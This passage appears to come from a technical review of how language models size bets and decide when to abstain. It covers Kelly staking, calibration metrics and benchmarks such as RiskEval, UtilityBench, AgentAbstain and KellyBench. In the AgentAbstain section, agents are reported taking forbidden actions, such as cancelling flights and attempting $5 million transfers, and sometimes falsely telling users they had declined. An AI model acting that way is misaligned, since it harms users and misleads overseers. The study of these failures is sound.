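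Kelly anticipated part of this. He explained that the logarithm appears because each bet multiplies the bankroll and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so that the law of large numbers applies, not because it expresses how the gambler values money. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* extends this argument by presenting log wealth as the growth rate that one person experiences over time. It also warns that if preferences can be chosen freely, they can be used to excuse reckless bets. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people's choices roughly fitted the logarithm when gains and losses compounded, and fitted plain expected money when they did not. This suggests that the logarithm is natural in compounding gambles, though it can't show that Tom is wrong.

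Harry Markowitz, whose replies Ziemba quotes, defended the more modest claim that, with probability one, the growth-maximising investor eventually gets ahead of a rival with a lower growth rate and stays ahead. He thought this made it fair to say that the first investor does better in the long run, but accepted that someone with a finite life and bills to pay may still prefer the rival's portfolio. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* found that the long run can be very long when the bets are risky.

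Levy (2025), in *The maximum geometric mean criterion*, supports Markowitz's view for mixes of stocks and bonds. The growth-maximising mix was also the one that investors with low risk aversion would prefer. For more cautious investors, it was the better choice over horizons of 12 to 15 years or more, under a test that ignores economically irrelevant preferences. Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, develop the objection by showing that, over long horizons, the best choice under most ways of valuing wealth depends on runs of luck that almost never happen. An investor like Tom should bet as a Kelly bettor would if good luck were more common than it is, while a very cautious investor should bet as a Kelly bettor would if bad luck were more common.

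A tester can't tell from the stake alone whether an agent has misjudged its chance of winning or has a different attitude to risk. At even odds and a true chance of 0.6, Tom would stake 38%, Dick 20% and Harriet 10%. A growth-maximiser would also stake 38% if it overestimated the chance as 0.69, or 10% if it underestimated the chance as 0.55. A tester who wants to treat departures from the Kelly stake as mistakes has to tell the agent beforehand that growth is the goal, and should also ask for its probabilities.

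### Where growth is a poor measure

Kelly gave the first exception, a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. His losses don't shrink his later stakes, so his gains and losses add up. The same is true for an agent that makes one small decision for each of a thousand unrelated customers. Average points under a suitable error penalty measure its performance better than log growth would.

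Growth is also an unsuitable measure for a single irreversible decision. The argument for the logarithm assumes many repeated decisions, and an agent that might delete a company's only copy of its records does not get repeated tries. A bankroll that reaches zero has a log growth of minus infinity, whatever the agent earned before, so all ruinous acts score the same. The people responsible therefore have to decide how bad each harm would be, as they do when setting an error penalty. Where the aim is to beat an opponent, as in Watson's quiz matches, the quantity to maximise is the chance of winning.

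### Four agents on every measure

The table assumes that D, like A, acts on its stated confidence when a test fixes the stake. Log growth is the only measure that separates all four agents, but it does not identify the cause of a low score. An agent that had A's accurate confidences but staked 98% on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones would have exactly the same growth as B.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Pairs it cannot separate |
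|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full coverage | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | All |
| Points per task, penalty of 4 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | A and D |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.74 | A and B, A and D, B and D |
| AURC | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.300 | 0.161 | A and B, A and D, B and D |
| E-AURC | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.250 | 0.111 | A and B, A and D, B and D |
| AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | A and B, A and D, B and D |
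| ECE | 0 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 | A and C, A and D, C and D |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.254 | 0.210 | 0.170 | A and D |
| Log loss | 0.509 | 0.837 | 0.611 | 0.509 | A and D |
| BAS | 0.412 | 0.139 | 0.339 | 0.412 | A and D |
| Log growth at even odds | 0.184 | −0.144 | 0.082 | 0.054 | None |

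## Do AI models abstain when their own confidence says they should?

Language models sometimes answer when their stated confidence is below the action threshold, which agents A, B, C and D never do. A hypothetical agent E states the same accurate confidences as A, 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones, but answers every task. At an error penalty of 4, it loses 0.5 points per task, as B does. B loses points because it is overconfident, while E loses them because it doesn't use its confidence to decide when to answer.

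### Error penalties from 0.1 to 100

RiskEval, which Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, tests models for E's fault. They gave ten models questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many disciplines). The instructions stated the usual points scheme, with an error penalty from 0.1 to 100, but did not mention the action threshold. Each model had to either answer or abstain, and to give its confidence as a number.

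Wang and colleagues define policy consistency as the share of questions on which a model's choice matches the one its stated confidence implies. Regret is the number of points a mismatched choice loses on average, assuming the stated confidence is correct. For a confidence *c* and an action threshold *t*,

regret = (1 + *L*) × |*c* − *t*| if the choice is mismatched, and 0 otherwise.

Regret is divided by 1 + *L* to compare results across penalties. At a penalty of 4, E's choices match its confidence only on the easy tasks, so its consistency is 50%. Each hard task has a regret of 5 × 0.3, or 1.5 points. The average over all tasks is 0.75, which is exactly the gap between A's score and E's. B has perfect consistency and no regret because both measures treat its stated confidence as accurate.

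The models hardly abstained more often as the penalty rose, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is reasonable because a penalty doesn't alter the chance of being right. At penalties up to 5, their choices mostly matched their confidence, but a model that states 0.9 confidence should answer at those penalties anyway. At penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.9, and the models' choices matched their confidence far less often on the two harder sets. Adding an instruction to abstain if confidence was too low made almost no difference.

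Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves and discarded every answer whose stated confidence was below it. The table shows average scores for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, across penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + *L*, so a score of −0.537 at a penalty of 10 would be a loss of 5.9 points per question.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score, model decides | Score, threshold decides |
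|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The threshold raised the score of all ten models, but all ten still scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because its confidence was so low that the threshold withheld nearly all its answers. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret and the second-highest consistency, but it gained much less from the threshold because many of its wrong answers had high enough confidence to pass. An outside threshold can correct only E's fault, and these models also had B's.

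The damage was much smaller on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all penalties, nine of the ten models scored above zero when they made their own decisions, and applying the threshold raised scores by 0.02 to 0.16.

### Does the stated number drive the decision?

A model may decide whether to answer based on an internal estimate that differs from the number it states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of their test. Low consistency might therefore mean that the model reports its uncertainty badly rather than that it ignores its uncertainty. The outside threshold works in either case, provided the stated number is at least somewhat informative.

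Barkan and colleagues found a much closer link between confidence and action. In their contract experiment, a model's stated chance of success strongly predicted whether it accepted a contract. Its decisions were roughly the best available given its stated chances and some aversion to risk. The problem was with the stated chances, because every model put its average chance of success above 50% even after seeing itself fail on half of the tasks.

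The two results conflict less than they appear to, because failure always cost $1 in the contract experiment, so it could not show whether a model would become more cautious if failure cost $10. Barkan and colleagues also estimated each model's attitude to risk from its own decisions, which makes it easier for those decisions to count as rational. Other evidence also suggests that confidence affects abstention. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Kumaran and colleagues in which interventions on a model's internal confidence influenced whether it abstained. Models plausibly have something like a confidence threshold but barely move it when the stakes change. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did move theirs, though not far enough.

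### When some errors cost more than others

A wrong drug dose can do much more harm than a wrong answer to a practice algebra problem. In October 2026, Lei and colleagues released a benchmark of 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for a wrong answer, *L*. Half come from 17 existing question sets and have answers. The other half come from AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, and call for a refusal because, for example, they lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. AbstentionBench has about 35,000 such questions in six categories. According to *AgentAbstain*, its main finding is that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solves the problem of knowing when to abstain.

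In UtilityBench, a right answer earns 1 point, as does refusing a question that has no proper answer. Refusing an answerable question costs *C* points, because the user must then look for help elsewhere. If an answerable question has a probability *p* of a right answer, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and for refusing it is −*C*. The model should therefore answer when

*p* ≥ (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*).

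With *C* = 0, this is the usual action threshold. Lei and colleagues set *C* to 2, which makes guessing much more attractive. At the median error penalty of 2, the threshold is zero, so any guess is at least as good as a refusal. The threshold rises to 0.51 at the mean penalty of 5.1 and to 0.97 at the highest, about 105.

Language models set the penalties for wrong answers. They looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where an error would do the most and the least harm, and a statistical model turned these choices into a scale. Twenty-five people made the same kind of judgement on 1,500 of the questions, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models'. The rankings agree well on which errors are worse, but they can't confirm how much worse. The designers chose to set the median penalty at twice the value of a right answer. Six of the seven judging models were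 also among the 20 that Lei and colleagues tested, though when setting penalties they judged the questions, not each other's answers.

Lei and colleagues prove that accuracy and AURC do not reflect how serious each error is. Suppose two systems give the same answers, including one minor error and one serious error. Their confidence rankings are identical except that the two errors swap places, with the second system more confident in the serious one. Right and wrong answers then appear in the same order in both rankings, so the systems have equal accuracy, AURC and E-AURC. But as a user lowers the confidence required to accept an answer, they will accept the serious error sooner from the second system.

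Their replacement, UtilityAUC, keeps the *k* most confident responses, replaces the rest with refusals and averages the points. It repeats this for every *k*, takes the area under the resulting curve and rescales it so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. Before rescaling, the two systems differ by

(*s* − *r*)(*L*₂ − *L*₁)/*n*²,

where *r* and *s* are the positions of the two errors among *n* responses and *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the lower and higher costs. With errors at positions 10 and 60 out of 100 and costs of 2 and 50, the difference is 0.24 points per question. Simply weighting the errors in AURC by their costs would not work as well, because it would ignore the value of right answers. An answer with a 10% chance of being right and an error cost of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.09. One with a 90% chance and a cost of 1 has an expected loss of 0.10, so it would rank lower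 despite being worth far more.

The main comparison covered 20 models, with reasoning switched off and instructions that hinted they could refuse. These five include the best and the worst of the 20.

| Model | UtilityAUC | Answerable questions answered correctly | Warranted refusals made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 61.7% | 91.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.779 | 70.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.735 | 60.8% | 79.6% |
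| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75.0% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.635 | 59.8% | 59.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of the 20 models on answerable questions but scored slightly below GPT-5. The published rates imply that on the answerable half, GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer errors than GPT-5 (22% against 25%) and refused less often (3% against 14%). Its lower score appears to come from the other half, where it answered 38% of the questions it should have refused, compared with GPT-5's 20%. Those answers show a failure to notice faulty questions, which is different from misjudging one's own knowledge. The gap between the two models is small, and GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score higher if far fewer than half of the questions were faulty. The ranking also depends on *C*. It is fairly stable for values from 0.5 to 4 but changes substantially from 16 upwards, where caution is heavily penalized.

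Reasoning had a similar effect within a single model. Lei and colleagues tested four models with reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised accuracy and lowered the share of warranted refusals in all four.

| Model, reasoning off → on | Answered correctly | Warranted refusals | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (high setting) | 61.3% → 76.6% | 78.5% → 62.5% | 0.699 → 0.732 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.8% → 75.9% | 85.6% → 68.4% | 0.727 → 0.729 |
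| Qwen3.7 Plus | 67.8% → 75.1% | 84.9% → 76.4% | 0.768 → 0.767 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 57.6% | 0.748 → 0.691 |

These tests did not rank responses by confidence. Every answer had a score of 1 and every refusal a score of 0. When Lei and colleagues instead ranked responses to a sample of 3,000 questions by stated confidence, UtilityAUC rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.029 to 0.065. As in RiskEval, the models' confidence therefore contained information that the models had not used in deciding whether to answer.

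Reminding models of the stakes was an unreliable fix. Without any hint, each of four models answered more than 70% of the questions, although they should have refused half. The plain hint raised their UtilityAUC by 0.07 to 0.13. An instruction to weigh the risks of each question before answering raised it by 0.14 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.10 for MiMo V2.5, but by only about 0.01 for GPT-5.6 Luna and less for Qwen3.7 Plus.

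### Accepting, declining and stopping whole tasks

An agent that takes on a whole task has to predict its success before it has an answer to check. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable models did not generally make better predictions. Only Anthropic's Claude models steadily became both less overconfident and better at telling which tasks they could solve as their capability rose.

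Barkan and colleagues tested whether models' predictions improve as they work. They gave ten models repair jobs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and asked each model to re-estimate its chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on jobs they would complete, but it also rose slowly on jobs they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the rest.

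AgentAbstain tests a harder case, where the agent should stop because acting would be wrong no matter how skilled it is. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated systems such as booking sites and banks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

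The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but abstained correctly in only 59.1% of the others. Only Opus 4.7 was better at abstaining than at acting. Models that completed the task calling for action in a pair were no more likely to abstain correctly on the other, and if anything were slightly less likely to.

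The agents were no more careful when an action would change something. When they had handled the first task in a pair correctly, they abstained correctly on the second 57.2% of the time if it involved such a change and 58.6% of the time if it only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million when they should have abstained, and failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took the action, or delivered what it should have withheld, and then told the user that it had declined.

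In 17.8% of those runs, the agent did nothing harmful but didn't say it was declining, which AgentAbstain counts as a failure. The agents did not state their confidence, so the test can't show whether they ignored their own doubts. However, in tasks where the reason to stop appeared partway through, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received the relevant information from a tool. AgentAbstain dates from July 2026, and the newest models it tested include GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so its scores may understate what the latest models can do.

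### Training, thresholds and selectors

Developers can train the model to abstain, put a threshold on its confidence, or train a separate selector to decide which answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on Qwen3-14B, using factual questions and thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. At a threshold of *t*, a right answer earned 1 − *t* and a wrong answer lost *t*. These are the usual points divided by 1 + *L*, so the scores are on the same scale as the RiskEval scores above.

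| Method | TriviaQA: score, coverage, selective risk | NQ-Open: score, coverage, selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141, 79%, 43% | −0.279, 57%, 74% |
| Model trained to abstain (best of four versions) | 0.009, 28%, 22% | −0.023, 10%, 49% |
| Threshold on raw confidence | −0.075, 71%, 36% | −0.229, 51%, 70% |
| Threshold on recalibrated confidence | 0.024, 20%, 23% | −0.031, 11%, 64% |
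| Separate calibrated selector | 0.042, 31%, 15% | −0.012, 10%, 43% |

The selector was a separate version of the same model. It was trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers, each marked right or wrong, to estimate the chance that a new answer was right. On TriviaQA it released more answers than the recalibrated threshold and made fewer errors. Most of the extra answers came at the 0.85 threshold, where only two of 2,000 answers passed using recalibrated confidence. The selector also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78.

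Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious, but the results varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues could not establish which training recipe was best. It was also slower, taking 23.7 hours for twelve training runs, while three runs for the selector took 1.9 hours. Even after training with varied penalties, raising the threshold in the instructions from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the model's coverage by only 2 percentage points. One possible reason is that this kind of training compares several responses to the same question. If all of them are answers, a higher penalty lowers all their rewards equally, so the model learns nothing about the penalty from the comparison. Some reward functions have a worse flaw and reward deliberate failure, as a later section explains.

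Zhang and colleagues also found that outside selection, using a threshold on the untrained model's semantic entropy, was hard to beat. They averaged selective risk over nine combinations of model and question set, matching coverage in each comparison. The threshold had a risk of 23.6%, against 29.0% for R-Tuning, which trains models on examples marked as beyond their knowledge. In the comparison with UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method, the threshold had a risk of 24.6% and UCPO 32.0%. TruthRL had a lower risk than the threshold, 26.9% against 31.3%, but only because of the better answers described earlier.

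The case for training is stronger when a model must decide before it answers. Yang and colleagues trained small models to either solve a problem or pass it on, and scored the quality of that choice from 0 to 1, giving both options equal weight. On mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the score of one model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.51 to 0.80. The best method that used only the question and did not train the model reached 0.57, while checking five finished answers for agreement reached 0.78. Training therefore led to decisions about as good as those from the agreement check, without having to produce the answers first.

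When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on "solve" and "delegate" labels alone, the models' own performance on mathematics fell to an average of 34% of its previous level. When they used reinforcement learning instead, it stayed at about 101%.

A system can also base its decision to abstain on evidence from outside the model. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) break a scientific claim into the conditions it requires, and a separate language model checks each condition against published text. The system measures the gap between support and contradiction for each essential condition, takes the largest gap as its confidence, and abstains when that gap is too small. They report that this substantially reduced errors at moderate coverage on two sets of scientific questions. But because only the largest gap counts, one well-supported condition can give the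 system high confidence even if the evidence for another is missing.

Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated every method they tried on TriviaQA. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, all of the methods scored below zero, so abstaining from every question would have been better. Part of the shortfall came from strict automatic grading. A review of 150 responses from both sets found 40 correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. Correcting the reviewed cases raised the selector's NQ-Open score from −0.012 to −0.004, still slightly worse than never answering.

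## How do AI agents perform when they size their own bets?

Tests of abstention fix the stake on every answer, so a model risks as much on a low-confidence answer as on a certain one. In 2026, several groups gave language models a bankroll or a betting budget and let them choose their own stakes. Most of the models lost money. The most informative tests also recorded the models' probabilities, which helps show whether a loss came from bad forecasts, badly chosen bets or stakes of the wrong size.

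### A season of Premier League betting

KellyBench, which Grady and colleagues at the company General Reasoning released in April 2026, replays the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, England's top football division. Each agent starts with a bankroll, which the paper scales to £100,000, and works through 120 matchdays. On each matchday, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' closing odds, and it can write and run code to forecast the results. It can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It then receives the results and player statistics, which it can use to update its forecasts. The agents have match results going back to 1993 but no internet access, and they take 500 to 1,000 actions to complete a season.

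The reward after each matchday is the change in log wealth,

*r* = ln(bankroll after the bets settle / bankroll before the bets).

Over a season, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting one, so the agent's task is to maximise log growth. Grady and colleagues require at least one bet per matchday so that agents can't avoid the work by sitting out the season. The bet can be as small as a penny, so an agent that finds no edge can still come close to abstaining.

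The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% makes the task harder. Someone who bet at random would lose about 5% of the money staked. Even a cautious agent that staked 2% of its bankroll on each of 200 bets would lose about 18% of its bankroll on average if it had no skill.

| Model | Average return, five runs | Best run | Worst run | Runs that ended at zero | Log loss minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
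| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made money, one each from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini. The agents were told to maximise log growth, but the headline figure is average return. A run that ends at zero has a log growth of minus infinity, so GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi, which each had at least one such run, would tie for last place on log growth.

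The order at the top is also uncertain. In the first release, which gave each of eight systems three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, according to El Cronista's newspaper report *Los modelos de IA pierden hasta la camisa apostando en la Premier*. With five runs, GPT-5.4 leads, but the difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance. These models are from early 2026, and the World Cup test described below used newer ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

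### Why the forecasts lost to the market

All five models forecast worse than the market on the bets they placed (see the last column of the table). Even small gaps compound over many bets. At fair odds, a bettor who stakes the full Kelly amount loses, on average, log wealth equal to the gap on each bet. Claude placed an average of 202 bets a season, so betting this way with a gap of 0.016, it would have lost about 3.2 in log wealth and kept 4% of its bankroll.

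The gaps on placed bets probably make the forecasts look worse than they were across all matches. An agent bets where its probability is furthest above the price, which is also where it is most likely to have made a large error. In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent measured its model's log loss at 0.974 against the market's 0.971, a much smaller gap than the average on placed bets.

Such an error led to a loss in the opening match of the season, when newly promoted Burnley were at home to Manchester City, the reigning champions. The odds implied a 12.5% chance of a Burnley win, but a forecasting model that Claude had built put it at 40.1%. Claude's staking code worked as intended and bet a quarter of the Kelly amount, which is the same as betting the full Kelly amount on a forecast of 19.4%. That was still far above 12.5%, so the code put 8% of the bankroll on Burnley. Claude also bet on a draw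 and on a low-scoring match, lost all three bets, and ended the day 12.7% down.

Agents had trouble with promoted teams throughout the test. Luton Town had no Premier League matches in the data, and Burnley and Sheffield United had few recent ones. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for such teams. In one Kimi run, the agent used Sheffield United's record over three decades and calculated an expected profit of 233% from betting on the team, which was bottom of the league. In a GLM-5 run, the agent noticed that its apparent edge on Luton came from missing data and wrote a rule to skip Luton's matches, but it kept betting on the other two promoted teams.

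Agents often identified a fault without fixing it. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three reports correctly attributing its losses to a fixed 25% chance of a draw and an exaggerated home advantage, but it changed neither. Claude, by contrast, rebuilt its model after the Burnley match to blend in the bookmakers' odds. It recovered from a low of about 61% of its starting bankroll to finish with almost as much as it started with.

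Runs in which the agent kept updating its approach had an average return of −11.1%, compared with −70.0% for runs in which it never did. The stronger models were also the ones that adapted, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to adaptation. In a very small comparison within one model, Gemini returned 33.7% in the only run in which it retrained its forecasts and averaged −91% in the other four.

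### Kelly code that never ran

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in 9 of the 25 runs the agent used no principled rule to set its stakes, and in 7 it wrote code for the Kelly formula and never used it. Kimi wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, but repeated formatting errors in its commands prevented it from using the function. A malformed command in the same run then staked about £114,000, or 98% of the remaining bankroll, on a match between Burnley and Luton.

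Other staking faults were less dramatic. GPT-5.4 replaced the Kelly formula with flat stakes, typically 4% to 8% of its bankroll. Gemini's one profitable run calculated its stakes from a fixed bankroll written into the code, so its stakes didn't grow with its winnings. Another Gemini run staked a total of 38% of its bankroll on 13 simultaneous bets on the second matchday and never recovered.

The two leading models limited their losses by staking little. Staking a fraction *k* of the Kelly amount in effect mixes the agent's probability with the price, as in the Burnley bet. Because the logarithm is concave, the mixture's log loss exceeds the market's by at most *k* times the agent's own gap. At a quarter of Kelly, Claude's gap of 0.016 would shrink to at most 0.004 per bet, leaving it at least 44% of its bankroll after 202 bets, before the bookmakers' margin. Claude mostly staked between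 15% and 25% of the Kelly amount, with caps on large bets, and kept 89% of its bankroll on average.

One GPT-5.4 run made the safest staking decision in the test. It concluded that it could not beat the closing odds, so it bet a penny on 60% of matchdays. For an agent with no edge, this was about the best strategy the rules allowed.

### Expert marks and human bettors

One season of results is a noisy measure of a strategy's quality, so Grady and colleagues asked people who had worked at quantitative betting funds to help write a 52-point marking scheme. For example, an agent could earn two points for betting a fraction of the Kelly stake, and one for using a special method for promoted teams or for accounting for false discoveries from testing many ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 26.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 22.3%. Gemini came last with 8.8%, behind even Kimi.

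Agents with higher marks tended to lose less. About 55% of the runs that scored 5 points or fewer went bankrupt, compared with 8% of those that scored 11 to 18. This is partly because the marking scheme gives points for careful staking. A better test was to give Claude the scheme before it started. Its score rose to 55.0%, and its average return over three runs was −0.7%. Giving it more than 30 research papers on football forecasting and betting did not produce a similar benefit.

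Grady and colleagues also gave two people a week each to build a strategy. One, who had two years of experience with football models, tried around 260 features of the data, kept fewer than 10, and made 5.1% from only 39 bets. The other, a deep-learning researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. A standard football model from the 1990s, used without an AI agent, lost 15.4%, a smaller loss than those of three of the five language models. The first person's result suggests that the available data could support a profit, but by that person's own probability estimates, the 39 bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall.

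### Could the models remember the results?

Developers trained these models after the season had ended, so the results were probably in the training data. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost their opening match 3–0 but had to rely on a forecasting model instead. The instructions told agents to follow a rules-based strategy and warned that betting on intuition would lose them their whole bankroll.

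Grady and colleagues found no sign that the agents cheated. They cite the agents' heavy losses and the fact that their strategies hardly changed during the season. An agent using remembered scores would have to keep adjusting its rules to fit them. It would be harder to detect an agent that remembered only that the season had been unusually high-scoring. Matches averaged 3.28 goals, compared with 2.67 historically, and higher scoring makes draws less common. Such an agent could leave out the usual correction for draws without saying why, and profit from it.

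A profit on KellyBench would therefore be harder to interpret than a loss. Grady and colleagues advise other testers to audit each run, and plan a live version once models begin to do well. The safeguard may also have had a drawback. In several runs, Claude recognised that its forecasts for promoted teams were implausible but bet on them anyway, reasoning that it should follow its model.

### Four forecasters at the World Cup

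An AI system cannot have memorized the results of matches that have not been played. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT running GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok in its Expert Mode to forecast all 104 matches, each about a day before it began. Each assistant searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss after 90 minutes, and staked up to $100 of virtual money. The bets paid out at real bookmakers' odds.

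| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| Market | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – | – | – | – |

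(These Brier scores add up the squared gaps for all three outcomes, so they are higher than the two-outcome scores in earlier sections. The returns are profits divided by the money staked, whereas KellyBench's are changes in the bankroll.)

The four agents named the same most likely outcome in 96 of the 104 matches (92%). The most accurate agents were wrong about 33 matches, and at most eight of those were matches where the agents disagreed, so all four were wrong together at least 25 times. Their probabilities also closely followed the market's. None had a better Brier score than the market, though Grok and Claude had very slightly better log losses.

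刘 (2026), in *12个国产AI猜了100场球*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports a similar pattern. Twelve Chinese models picked the right outcome 65.7% of the time over the first 100 matches, and all twelve were wrong about the same 15 matches, 11 of which were draws. A draw is rarely the most likely of the three outcomes, so a forecaster who has to name one outcome will miss most draws even with perfect probabilities. The missed draws therefore don't necessarily mean that the models' probabilities were bad.

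Because the agents' forecasts were so similar, most of the difference in returns came from which bets they chose. An agent can agree that the favourite will probably win and still back the underdog because the odds look generous. Claude did this often. It placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite and lost 24% of the money it staked on them. ChatGPT placed 36% of its bets against the favourite and lost 14% of the money staked on those bets, while Gemini placed 14% and lost 12%.

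Three of the four agents lost money when they bet against the market. The paper's abstract describes such bets as unprofitable for all four, but its results table lists a 33% profit for Grok. Grok made only five of these bets, far too few to show that it had found something the market had missed.

Betting on favourites also happened to pay off in this tournament. Teams that the market gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time. A flat $100 bet on the market favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the agents made. The return would have been 10.0% of the $10,400 staked, almost the same as Grok's. Grok backed the favourite in 95% of its bets, so its result is close to what this rule would have earned with less money staked. Claude's preference for underdogs might have looked like good judgement in a tournament with more upsets.

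### Did the stakes follow confidence?

Ding and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each agent's stakes and its confidence in the outcome it backed. A correlation of 1 would mean that stakes rose in a straight line with confidence, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude, which tended to stake more when it was less confident.

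They describe Grok's staking as Kelly-like, but the Kelly stake depends on the edge. It is larger for an underdog with a 35% chance at a price of 0.28 than for a favourite with an 80% chance at 0.80. Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with the edge it claimed, so it was mostly betting more on stronger favourites. Claude's negative correlation would make sense for an agent that had found underpriced underdogs. Its bets lost money because those underdogs didn't win often enough, and a different staking formula would not have changed that.

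The stakes are harder to judge because each match came with a new $100 budget and winnings didn't carry over. To maximise expected profit under those rules, an agent should stake the full $100 whenever it has an edge and nothing when it doesn't, like Kelly's gambler with a weekly allowance. Ding and colleagues criticise Gemini's average stake of $84 for making its results more volatile. But if Gemini had an edge, high stakes were a reasonable way to pursue expected profit. Its mistake was to bet on 103 of 104 matches with probabilities slightly worse than the market's.

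### The same forecasts under five trading rules

To isolate the effect of staking more cleanly, researchers can keep the forecasts fixed and change only how the system acts on them. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Raven-Agent, a system they built to trade on Polymarket, an online market where people buy and sell contracts on future events. They took the probabilities, market prices and decisions that the system had stored during live trading and replayed them under five rules. They held each position until its event settled, or valued it at the market price on a fixed date if the event had not settled by then.

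| Rule | Trades | Total stake | Return on stakes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| The same trades, with stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 on forecasts with an edge above 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that pass the full filter | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
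| The filtered trades, with a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

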